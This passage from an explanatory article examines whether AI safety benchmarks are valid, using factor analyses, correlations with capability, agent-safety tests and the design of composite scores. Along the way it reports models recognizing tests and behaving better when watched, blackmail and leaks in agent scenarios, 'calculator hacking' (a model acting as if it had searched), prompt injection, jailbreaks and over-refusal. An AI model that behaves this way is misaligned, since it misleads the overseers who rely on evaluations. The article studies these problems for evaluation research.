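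They also tried adaptive tests, which choose each new item based on the model's replies so far. With about ten items, these tests estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items, at 1–3% of the cost of the full benchmarks. The advantage shrinks as the test gets longer. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

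These tests are too coarse to compare models with similar scores. The paper by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reports that the refusal test's typical error in predicting full benchmark scores was 0.047. If those scores run from 0 to 1, the test is typically off by nearly five points out of 100, far too much to separate two models one point apart. Their blog post about the study instead describes errors of this size as about 5% of a standard deviation, but the rankings would then have been almost perfect, which they were not.

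A short test also has the faults of the long test it was drawn from. If HarmBench doesn't predict how models behave after release, ten well-chosen HarmBench items won't either. The short test may need recalibrating for new models, because an item that separates today's models may be too easy for the next generation.

Researchers who shorten capability tests can check whether a score on one benchmark predicts accuracy on others. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies adaptive testing to safety benchmarks, calls this check ill-posed for safety because the benchmarks cover different harms instead of one competence. That goes too far for some pairs. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.89, so it is sensible to ask whether a HarmBench score predicts a SORRY-Bench score. The question makes much less sense for HarmBench and TruthfulQA.

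### HELM Safety depends on one refusal test

HELM Safety gives equal weight to five datasets. BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias. Two AI judges grade the replies on the other four: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest and AnthropicRedTeam (a collection of attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model). Stewart and colleagues began their audit of the suite with the idea that these four might all measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

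Three of the four tests no longer separate most models. Across the 81 models in the audit, the average pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest were between 0.92 and 0.94, while the average on HarmBench was 0.67. Evaluators call a test saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item. Kaiyom and colleagues warned of possible saturation when they launched HELM Safety in 2024, and Stanford AIMS now marks SimpleSafetyTests as saturated in its catalogue. A harder version may be slow to arrive because the software behind the suite entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

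As a result, most of the differences in refusal that HELM Safety measures come from HarmBench, so HarmBench's effective weight (its share of the variation in the composite) is probably well above the one fifth in the formula. A top score on the saturated tests doesn't mean that a model refuses reliably under attack. When Kaiyom and colleagues added adversarial strings to the HarmBench prompts, the scores of nine models fell by an average of 26%. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 0.898 to 0.602, below GPT-4o mini, which dropped from 0.849 to 0.765. If the strings had only made the same test harder, the models' ranking should have stayed mostly the same. But nine models is a small sample, and a given set of strings may happen to work better on some models than on others.

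### Several dimensions within HarmBench

Since only HarmBench still had enough variation, Stewart and colleagues tested whether one attribute could explain its results. Its 199 standard items are direct requests for something harmful, its 99 contextual items place the request in a longer scenario, and its 100 copyright items are requests for protected text, such as a passage from a book. The team counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks.

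They hid a random fifth of the responses, fitted statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each model predicted the hidden responses. They did this with five different splits. They measured accuracy by log-loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the actual response. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.693.

| Statistical model | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses |
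|---|---|---|
| Two parameters per item | 1 | 0.470 |
| Difficulty only | 1 | 0.330 |
| Two parameters plus a minimum chance of passing | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two parameters, every item free to load on every dimension | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two parameters, one dimension per kind of item | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two parameters, one dimension per subject of harm | 7 | 0.255 |

The first row looks like a fitting failure. The difficulty-only version is a special case of the two-parameter one, yet it did better even on the data used for fitting, which shouldn't happen if the software had found the best solution. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.322, the best result for one dimension, and 0.258 for three. The probability given to the right outcome in a typical prediction rises from about 72% to 77%. The gain is modest, so a single dimension captures a good deal, but the three-dimensional version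 predicted better on all five splits.

The three-dimensional version also did better than versions in which every item could load on every dimension. It has far fewer quantities to estimate, so it is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. This suggests that the division into standard, contextual and copyright items reflects a real difference in how models respond.

Ability on the copyright items correlates at only 0.451 with ability on standard items and 0.603 with ability on contextual items, while ability on standard and contextual items correlates at 0.785. Stewart and colleagues think memorization is the likely reason. A model can reproduce a page of a novel only if it memorized the text in training, so a model that never did passes without refusing. But a model may be able to work out a recipe for a dangerous chemical from general knowledge, and then it passes only if it refuses.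 A high HarmBench score can thus come partly from strict refusal and partly from not having memorized copyrighted books.

The team then removed the copyright items to see whether the rest formed a single dimension. Separate dimensions for standard and contextual items still gave better predictions on all five splits, but the gap was small (0.278 against 0.293). The one-dimensional model in this comparison was the two-parameter version, which had fitted the full set badly. The team chose it because the two-dimensional version directly extends it, but poor fitting could explain some of the gap. Stewart and colleagues don't claim that this result shows two distinct attributes. The two kinds of item have a correlation of 0.785, so a HarmBench score without the copyright items would come much closer to measuring a single tendency to refuse.

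### Items that seem to favour one developer

Stewart and colleagues also looked for differential item functioning between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and compared the two groups' odds of passing each item within each band. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they simulated 5,000 tables of results in which the developer had no effect. They flagged an item only if its difference exceeded the largest difference in 95% of those tables.

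The team first matched models on a single ability across all of HarmBench, and 13 of the 398 items were flagged. Only one flag remained when the team matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items.

Averaging can by itself cause items to be flagged as biased towards one developer. Suppose two developers' models have the same overall pass rate, but one developer's models do better on copyright and the other's on direct requests. Matching the models on overall pass rate makes individual items look biased, when the models actually differ on these two broader attributes. Matching them on each attribute removes the apparent bias.

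Although the number of flagged items fell from 13 to 1, equally matched models from the two companies may still differ on more than one item. Under a looser threshold, which would flag about 20 of the 398 items by chance, the count fell from 94 to 50. The separate ability estimates also come from the same items being tested and can absorb real differences between developers, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge.

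The method is meant to ignore overall differences in safety, as a second comparison illustrates. Models available only through their developers passed 78% of the HarmBench items, while models with openly published weights passed 51%. Yet the strict threshold flagged no items in this comparison, because models of equal ability passed the same items at similar rates.

### How robust the findings are

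These analyses rest on 134 and 81 models, whereas developers of tests for people usually have thousands of test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and found the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half. Those items kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other half. The figure rose to 76% when the team added statistical assumptions that discourage extreme estimates, which they used throughout.

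Many of the models also come from the same companies, and models from one company often share training data and methods. Alibaba alone supplied 36 of the 192. If a company's training raises HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores together, including dozens of its models can make the two tests look more alike than they are. Repeating the analysis with one model per family would show how much this matters. Kearns doubts that AI models form a stable population, since companies may release only those that test well and the field changes quickly. Neither study includes Claude Opus 5 or Claude Mythos Preview.

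A correlation across existing models also needn't hold for future ones. If developers learned to make models refuse harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones, the negative correlation with OR-Bench-Hard would weaken, and the same tests would appear to have a different structure.

Tests that share a grading method, such as an AI judge, also share its mistakes, which can make their scores correlate. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the three factors line up exactly with three ways of grading. Language models graded all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, smaller specialized models graded the two on the truthfulness factor, and a string match graded the two on the contextual harm factor. Part of the factor structure may therefore come from the graders. Shared grading is unlikely to explain all of it, since it gives no obvious reason for scores on OR-Bench-Hard and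 HarmBench to move in opposite directions. Grading every reply with the same judge would help to show how much the graders contribute.

Stewart and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same two judges for every HarmBench item. But those judges may make different mistakes on copyright than on bomb-making, and the team did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier.

Random error also affects how closely related the tests appear. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected replies from the same services more than once, the mark changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA items, against 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer. This noise pulls correlations towards zero, which makes tests look more separate than they are. The team therefore regards its findings of shared structure as conservative. However, much of the noise should average out over TruthfulQA's 817 items.

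It is also unclear whether there are two factors or three. The standard checks disagree, and one favours two. The team ran a second analysis on the individual items, without assuming that each benchmark measures one ability. Adding a second dimension improved predictions for models left out of the fitting more than twice as much as adding a third. The team treats "at least two" as the firm conclusion, which is enough to reject a single safety dimension.

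The names of the factors are less certain than their number. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but Do-Not-Answer belongs to the factor called truthfulness and AdvBench to the one called contextual harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarize patterns in the loadings and aren't necessarily validated constructs. Showing that the second factor is truthfulness would require checking that it predicts truthful behaviour elsewhere.

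### Capability tests share more

The case for a single dimension is stronger for capability tests than for safety tests. Kearns analysed 4,395 openly released models on 19 reasoning and language tasks and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. The average among the eight safety benchmarks is 0.10. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests, since the 19 tasks belong to one benchmark and none of them penalizes what another rewards, as OR-Bench-Hard does among the safety benchmarks.

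In the simplest analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common. Larger models scored higher on it, and Kearns concludes that it mostly stands in for model size. When Kearns included size in the analysis and put the scores on a logistic scale, three factors with shares of 41%, 36% and 14% replaced the dominant one. The logistic scale alone gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale seems to be enough to break up the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from each task's scores lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of what capability tests have in common.

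## Safety scores that track capability, refusal or test recognition

Factor analysis can show that scores on several tests rise and fall together, but not why. Some models might do well on every refusal test because they are safer, because they are more capable, or because they refuse almost everything. To tell these explanations apart, researchers compare the scores with a measure from outside the tests.

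### Convergent, discriminant and criterion validity

A score has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same attribute. To check this, an evaluator gives the same models a second test of that attribute, preferably with different items and a different grading method, and correlates the two sets of scores. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench do well on this check, though they share a grading method.

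Discriminant validity means that a score is distinct from measures of other attributes. To check it, the evaluator correlates the score with a test of something else, such as general knowledge. The correlation needn't be zero, but it should be clearly weaker than the score's correlation with other measures of the same attribute. Campbell and Fiske set out both checks in a 1959 psychology paper.

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts an outcome that matters in its own right. It covers the predictive and concurrent validity in Cronbach and Meehl's list. To test it for a safety score, an evaluator would record several models' scores before release, count their harmful replies in ordinary use afterwards, and check whether the models with higher scores produced fewer.

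### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran the discriminant check on dozens of safety benchmarks and models. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, and rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them one capability score per model:

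$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} v_j B_{ij}$$

Here *B_ij* is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j*. Among all weights whose squares add up to 1, the analysis uses the *v_j* that give the models' capability scores the largest variance. The capability score captured 70.8% of the variance in the 12 tests.

The team then correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that higher meant safer.

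| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
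| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and by that standard ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability and computing power. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They asked evaluators to publish each new benchmark's correlation with capability and to design benchmarks whose scores don't depend on capability.

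Sometimes the dependence is built into the scoring formula. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, is the average squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = E\big[(p_C - C)^2\big] + E\big[p_C(1-p_C)\big]$$

A Brier score, where lower is better, has two parts. The first is the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence, and only this part measures calibration. The second depends only on how often the model is right. Suppose one model's stated confidence is always 60% and it is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model's stated confidence is always 99% and it is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its score is better, at about 0.10. Across chat models, Brier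 scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based on the first part alone correlated at 0.20.

WMDP is a knowledge test with the sign reversed, so a more capable model gets a worse score. Ren and colleagues are right that this makes it a poor tool for safetywashing. But its correlation of −0.88 with capability is as much a failure of discriminant validity as +0.88 would be, because capability still largely determines a model's rank.

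These correlations come from a sample of models available in 2024, with Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B among the strongest. They may not hold for today's models.

### Whether a link with capability disqualifies a score

A score that closely tracks capability can still measure safety, because some safety properties result from capability. For example, a model has to work out which text came from its user before it can ignore an instruction hidden in a web page, and it has to know that two medicines interact before it can warn someone against mixing them. Becoming more capable at these tasks makes a model safer in those respects.

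Ren and colleagues accept that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and correlates with capability, more capable models will probably have more of that property. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that bigger models won't solve anyway. That advice is easier to defend than their claim that a high correlation with capability means a benchmark probably measures capability instead of a distinct safety attribute.

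A third possible explanation for the correlation is that the companies that train the most capable models also spend the most on safety training. Capability and safety scores would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

Holding capability fixed would give better evidence. A developer could train one base model with and without extra safety training and see whether the score changes. Researchers can also compare equally capable models and check whether those with better safety scores also behave better in other settings. Even where greater capability improves a safety property, total risk may still rise, as with Mythos Preview.

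### A test on agents

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer choosing a model could use agent-safety benchmarks interchangeably. These benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers ran four of them on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What earns a good score | Models with a score |
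|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Label 571 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe | Correct labels | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Handle 300 tool results that contain hidden instructions | Ignoring the instructions | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Respond to 44 harmful multi-step tasks | Completing little of the task | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Do 100 simulated office tasks that contain hidden instructions | Ignoring the instructions | 5 |

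The three benchmarks' rankings of models barely agreed. R-Judge specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels as safe, had a correlation of 0.30 with InjecAgent scores and 0.02 with AgentHarm scores. The correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm was −0.33. Among the 18 models with all three scores, Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent.

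The choice of items is unlikely to explain why the three benchmarks rank the models differently, because random halves of the same benchmark ranked them almost identically. Wang and colleagues don't treat the disagreement as a flaw in any one benchmark, since the three test different behaviours. But if a developer reports only one of them as "agent safety", that choice largely determines which model looks safest. InjecAgent and AgentDojo should agree, because both test resistance to hidden instructions, but five models were too few to check whether they do.

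Correlations between benchmarks can mislead when only a few models are tested. An early version of the study, with seven models, found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between spotting danger and refusing to cause it. The correlation disappeared with 18 models. Among random sets of seven drawn from those 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

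Next, Wang and colleagues controlled for capability, which they measured by averaging each model's results on two exam-style tests, MMLU and GPQA. They used partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores agree once the part that capability predicts is gone. The standard formula is

$$r_{xy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

where *x* and *y* are the two scores and *c* is capability. If two safety scores correlate at 0.50, and each correlates with capability at 0.70, the partial correlation is only 0.02. Wang and colleagues used a close variant based on ranks.

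They compared the safety scores with three outside measures: completing simulated retail tasks (τ²-bench), avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing harmful requests under three jailbreaks.

| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (no adjustment) | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity (adjusted for capability) | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
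| InjecAgent (adjusted for capability) | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm (adjusted for capability) | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Only the 0.72 stands out among the adjusted figures. Its 95% interval is 0.17 to 0.97 when the team resamples the developers. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the 0.72 is convergent evidence for that one attribute. It doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general, and AgentHarm's link with avoiding blackmail is weak.

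The other adjusted figures are mostly inconclusive. With 18 models, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4, which would matter to anyone choosing a model. The small values in the task-success column therefore don't establish discriminant validity.

The capability row is also unstable. When Wang and colleagues added 19 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks moved from −0.44 to −0.16, a change that chance could explain. Exam-style capability also can't account for the large differences between individual models. At nearly the same measured capability, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

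### The limits of partial correlation

Partial correlation can show whether two scores agree more than their shared link with measured capability would predict, but it can't account for unmeasured capability. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning through exam questions, so a remaining correlation might still come from skill with tools or planning. Partial correlation also can't account for a shared grading method. OpenAI models graded both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, but replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Google model only lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.67.

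Adjusting for capability can also remove real differences in safety. If capability helps a model notice hidden instructions, the adjustment removes that benefit from the score. Similarly, experienced drivers may crash less because they notice hazards sooner, so adjusting crash rates for experience would hide part of what makes them safe. Whether to adjust depends on the question. A developer who wants to know if its safety training worked should adjust or, better, run the experiment, but a customer who wants the model that resists attacks best has no reason to adjust.

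How a test is scored can matter as much as the adjustment. Wang and colleagues scored the same R-Judge replies in two ways. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, while specificity had a correlation of only 0.16.

### Scores that reward refusal or failure

A program that answers every message with "I can't help with that" would get full marks for refusing harmful requests and for resisting prompt injection. A composite of those two scores would rank this useless program above every real model.

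Adding a test of harmless requests mostly fixes this. Suppose a model refuses a share *q* of all requests without regard to their content. Its score is *q* on harmful requests and 1 − *q* on harmless ones, so the equally weighted average is

$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = 0.5$$

whatever *q* is. The model can beat 50% only by telling the two kinds of request apart. With harmful requests alone, its score is simply *q*, and more refusal always helps. This is one reason to keep an over-refusal test in a composite even though it correlates negatively with the refusal tests.

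R-Judge has a similar weakness. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. On balanced accuracy, the program would score 0.5, the same as random guessing.

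Blanket refusal doesn't seem to explain the AgentHarm results. Across 17 models, the correlation between over-refusal and AgentHarm safety was about zero, although the two models that refused harmless requests most often, Claude 3 Haiku (60%) and o3-mini (30%), came second and fourth on AgentHarm.

Incompetence is harder to rule out as a reason for a good score, because AgentHarm gives a model credit for failing at a harmful task whether it refused or just couldn't do it. Llama-3.1-8B may rank first partly because it is one of the weakest models in the group. HarmBench's copyright items probably have a similar flaw, as Stewart and colleagues suspected.

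A model's InjecAgent score depends on how invalid replies are counted. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 replies were valid, and among those it resisted 32% of the attacks. Counting every invalid reply as safe raises its score to 74%, while counting every one as a successful attack lowers it to 12%. More capable models tended to give more valid replies, so the rule for counting invalid ones can create or hide a link between safety and capability.

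### Recognizing a test

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In an invented example, a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when it recognizes a test and 85% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 40% of the test items as tests, it scores 89. A successor that recognizes 60% scores 91, although both models treat ordinary users the same way. This two-point gain is twice the gap between models A and B.

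Test recognition is common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. The model said yes for at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test and for 5.4% of real conversations. Models mention evaluation less often when they aren't asked about it. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

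Test recognition matters for a score if it changes behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 openly released models on harmful requests from HarmBench in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, and with 13.2% when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the reply.

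Nayan and colleagues take this as a warning that benchmarks make models look safer than they are. But compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. Perhaps any hint that the answer matters makes these models more careful. Telling a model about a grader also differs from letting it infer that it is being tested.

Anthropic tried a more direct method on Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from an application's developer, while most other results hardly changed. Its ordinary behaviour may therefore be somewhat worse than its scores suggest. Anthropic also offered another explanation, that the model spots misuse partly by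 wondering whether it is being tested. If so, suppressing that thought would damage a skill the model also uses with real customers.

Test recognition could also make a model look less safe than it is. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) attributes some bad behaviour in tests to models playing along with what researchers seem to want. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes signs of test recognition that appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects". However, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

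### Predicting behaviour after release

Little evidence shows that safety scores predict behaviour in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, but it could still be a useful predictor of it.

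Even an accurate refusal rate doesn't measure how often harm occurs, because people make some requests far more often than others. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. For Claude 3 Haiku, they report refusal rates of 97.8% for self-harm and 84.8% for sexual content. Their formula gives about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content, though their table lists about 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their figures. The method assumes that refusal rates from the test hold in real use, and that assumption needs checking.

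The OpenAI study is the most direct check so far. Williams and colleagues took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates.

They also checked an existing OpenAI safety test built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the existing test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 92% for replaying past conversations. The comparison rests on few cases because the existing test covers only nine kinds of misbehaviour, but it is evidence against the criterion validity of a conventional safety test.

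Replaying conversations also has limits as a way to predict rates of misbehaviour. Across 60 predictions, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that may only reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product.

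The study covers one company's models, and that company's own staff ran it. It used the same AI graders before and after release, so a consistent grading mistake would look like a successful prediction. It tested kinds of misbehaviour separately, so it doesn't show whether a composite safety score predicts anything about ordinary use.

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can try replaying public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), by two members of the OpenAI team, examines this approach. Using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the full team correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would misbehave less. Their estimates of misbehavior rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data.

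## How scaling, weighting and averaging shape the score

A developer would need a formula to combine the components of a safety score even if every component predicted how models behave in real use. The same invented results for models A and B can put B one point ahead, fifty points ahead or nearly nineteen points behind, depending on the formula and on which other models the developer tests. Each step in the formula depends on an assumption about how much each kind of safety matters or how the tests relate to one another.

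### Scaling

Raw percentages have fixed end points, so model A's 92 for refusing harmful requests stays at 92 whichever other models the developer tests. Averaging them treats a point as worth the same on every test. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) points out that if points are easier to gain on one test than on another, the average rewards progress on the easier test more.

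A standard score gives a model's distance from the average of the pool, meaning the set of models under comparison, in units of the pool's standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Dividing each test's scores by their standard deviation across the pool of models puts every test in the same units, but it also gives small differences more weight on tests where the models score similarly. Suppose the standard deviations are 2 points on harmful requests, 6 on harmless ones, 10 on truthfulness and 8 on prompt injection. B's changes relative to A become +2.5, −1.0, +0.1 and +0.5, so B leads by 0.53 on average. In a different pool, where the standard deviations are 10 on harmful requests and 3 on harmless ones, the changes are +0.5, −2.0, +0.1 and +0.5, and A leads by 0.23.

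Min-max scaling, which earlier turned a judge's score of 7 into 66.7, is harmless when its end points are the lowest and highest possible scores. But evaluators often use the lowest and highest scores in the pool, so the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100. The table shows how this scaling affects A and B when the developer adds a third invented model, C, which is much weaker on three of the four tests.

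| Component | Raw scores (A, B, C) | Rescaled without C (A, B) | Rescaled with C (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 92, 97, 57 | 0, 100 | 87.5, 100, 0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 85, 79, 82 | 100, 0 | 100, 0, 50 |
| Truthfulness | 70, 71, 31 | 0, 100 | 97.5, 100, 0 |
| Resisting prompt injection | 81, 85, 45 | 0, 100 | 90, 100, 0 |
| Average | 82.0, 83.0, 53.8 | 25, 75 | 93.8, 75.0, 12.5 |

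Without C, B's one-point lead grows to fifty points. With C in the pool, A wins easily, although A's and B's replies are the same as before. C widens the range on three tests, so A's deficits there count for less. On harmless requests the range is still only six points, so B still gets 0.

### Weighting

If the composite is a formative index, equal weights express a judgment that its components matter equally. If it is supposed to track one underlying attribute, equal weights assume that every item is equally related to that attribute. *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, notes that a plain total is a sufficient statistic under the Rasch model but not under the two-parameter model. "Sufficient" means that the total contains everything the replies can reveal about an AI model's ability. The Rasch model is the version of item response theory in which all items have the same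 discrimination.

The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability of a model's replies under the two-parameter model:

$$\ln L = \sum_j \Big[ y_j a_j(\theta - b_j) - \ln\big(1 + e^{a_j(\theta - b_j)}\big) \Big]$$

Here *y_j* is 1 if the model passes item *j* and 0 if it fails, and *a_j* is the item's discrimination. The replies affect the estimate of ability *θ* only through the sum of *a_j y_j*, so each pass should count in proportion to *a_j*. Suppose three items have discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5. A model that passes only the first gets 2, and a model that passes only the other two gets 1.5. A plain count of passes would put the second model ahead.

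Statistical weights like these don't measure how important each item is. If nearly every model refused a request for nerve agent instructions, that item would reveal little about how models differ, but failing it could still be worse than failing all the others.

Adding a near-duplicate test changes the weights even if nobody edits the formula. Suppose the developer adds a second test of harmful requests, on which A and B again score 92 and 97. A's average rises to 84.0 and B's to 85.8, so B's lead grows from 1.0 to 1.8 points, because refusing harmful requests now has a weight of 40%. Including both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would have a similar effect. The second test does make the measurement of refusal more precise, and a developer can keep that benefit without the extra weight by averaging the two refusal tests first and counting the result as one test.

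### Averaging rules

An arithmetic mean lets a gain anywhere offset an equal loss anywhere else. B's changes of +5, −6, +1 and +4 add up to 4, which makes one point when divided among four components. The geometric mean multiplies the components instead:

$$G = \prod_{k=1}^{K} x_k^{w_k}$$

With four equal weights, the geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the component scores. Model D in the next table, also invented, has perfect scores on three components and 28 on the fourth.

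| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| Geometric mean | 81.6 | 82.5 | 72.7 |
| Worst component | 70 | 71 | 28 |

The choice between the arithmetic and geometric means matters a great deal for D but hardly at all for A and B, because none of their scores is very low. Under the geometric mean, a one-point gain on component *k* raises the composite by about *w_k G*/*x_k*, so a point adds more where a model is weak. For model A, a point of truthfulness adds 0.29 and a point for refusing harmful requests adds 0.22, while under the arithmetic mean both add 0.25. Gains on some components can still offset losses on others, but if any component is zero, gains elsewhere can't raise the composite.

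The ranking from a geometric mean also depends on whether the developer averages the rates at which attacks succeed or the rates at which the model resists them. Suppose attacks succeed against one model 1% of the time on one test and 16% on another, and against a second model 6% of the time on both. The geometric mean of the attack success rates is 4% for the first model and 6% for the second, so the first looks safer. The geometric mean of the resistance rates is 91.2% for the first and 94.0% for the second, so the second looks safer. An arithmetic mean gives the same order either way.

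Reporting the worst component makes sense if attackers will look for a model's weakest point. But B's score of 71 and A's score of 70 reflect only truthfulness, so the six points B lost on harmless requests have no effect. The rule also ranks 71 on truthfulness below 79 on harmless requests, even though the truthfulness test may be harder.

A developer can also count critical failures separately and keep them out of the average. Model A failed on 32 of the 400 harmful requests and model B on 12. Suppose one of A's failures and three of B's gave working instructions for a nerve agent. B's composite is still a point higher, but with those counts reported beside it, the developer would struggle to defend announcing B as the safer model. Someone has to decide in advance which failures are critical, and counts this small vary a lot by chance.

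### A composite built from twelve models

The composite score in Pal combines several of these choices. It has four sub-scores: how often jailbreaks succeed, how often replies neither clearly refuse nor clearly comply, how much jailbreaks raise the success rate over plain requests (the uplift), and how much the success rate differs between cybercrime requests and requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Pal rescales each sub-score by min-max across the twelve models tested, with 100 as the best, and takes the geometric mean of the four.

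Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 100 because it was the best of the twelve models on all four sub-scores, even though jailbreaks succeeded against it 9.4% of the time. The worst model on any sub-score gets 0 for the whole composite, however well it does on the rest. Mixtral-8x7B complied with 41.0% of the jailbreaks. Rates across the twelve models run from 9.4% to 70.8%, so its sub-score is about 48.5, and its composite is about 58. If Pal had tested only the six larger models, Mixtral would have been the worst of them on this sub-score and its composite would have been 0.

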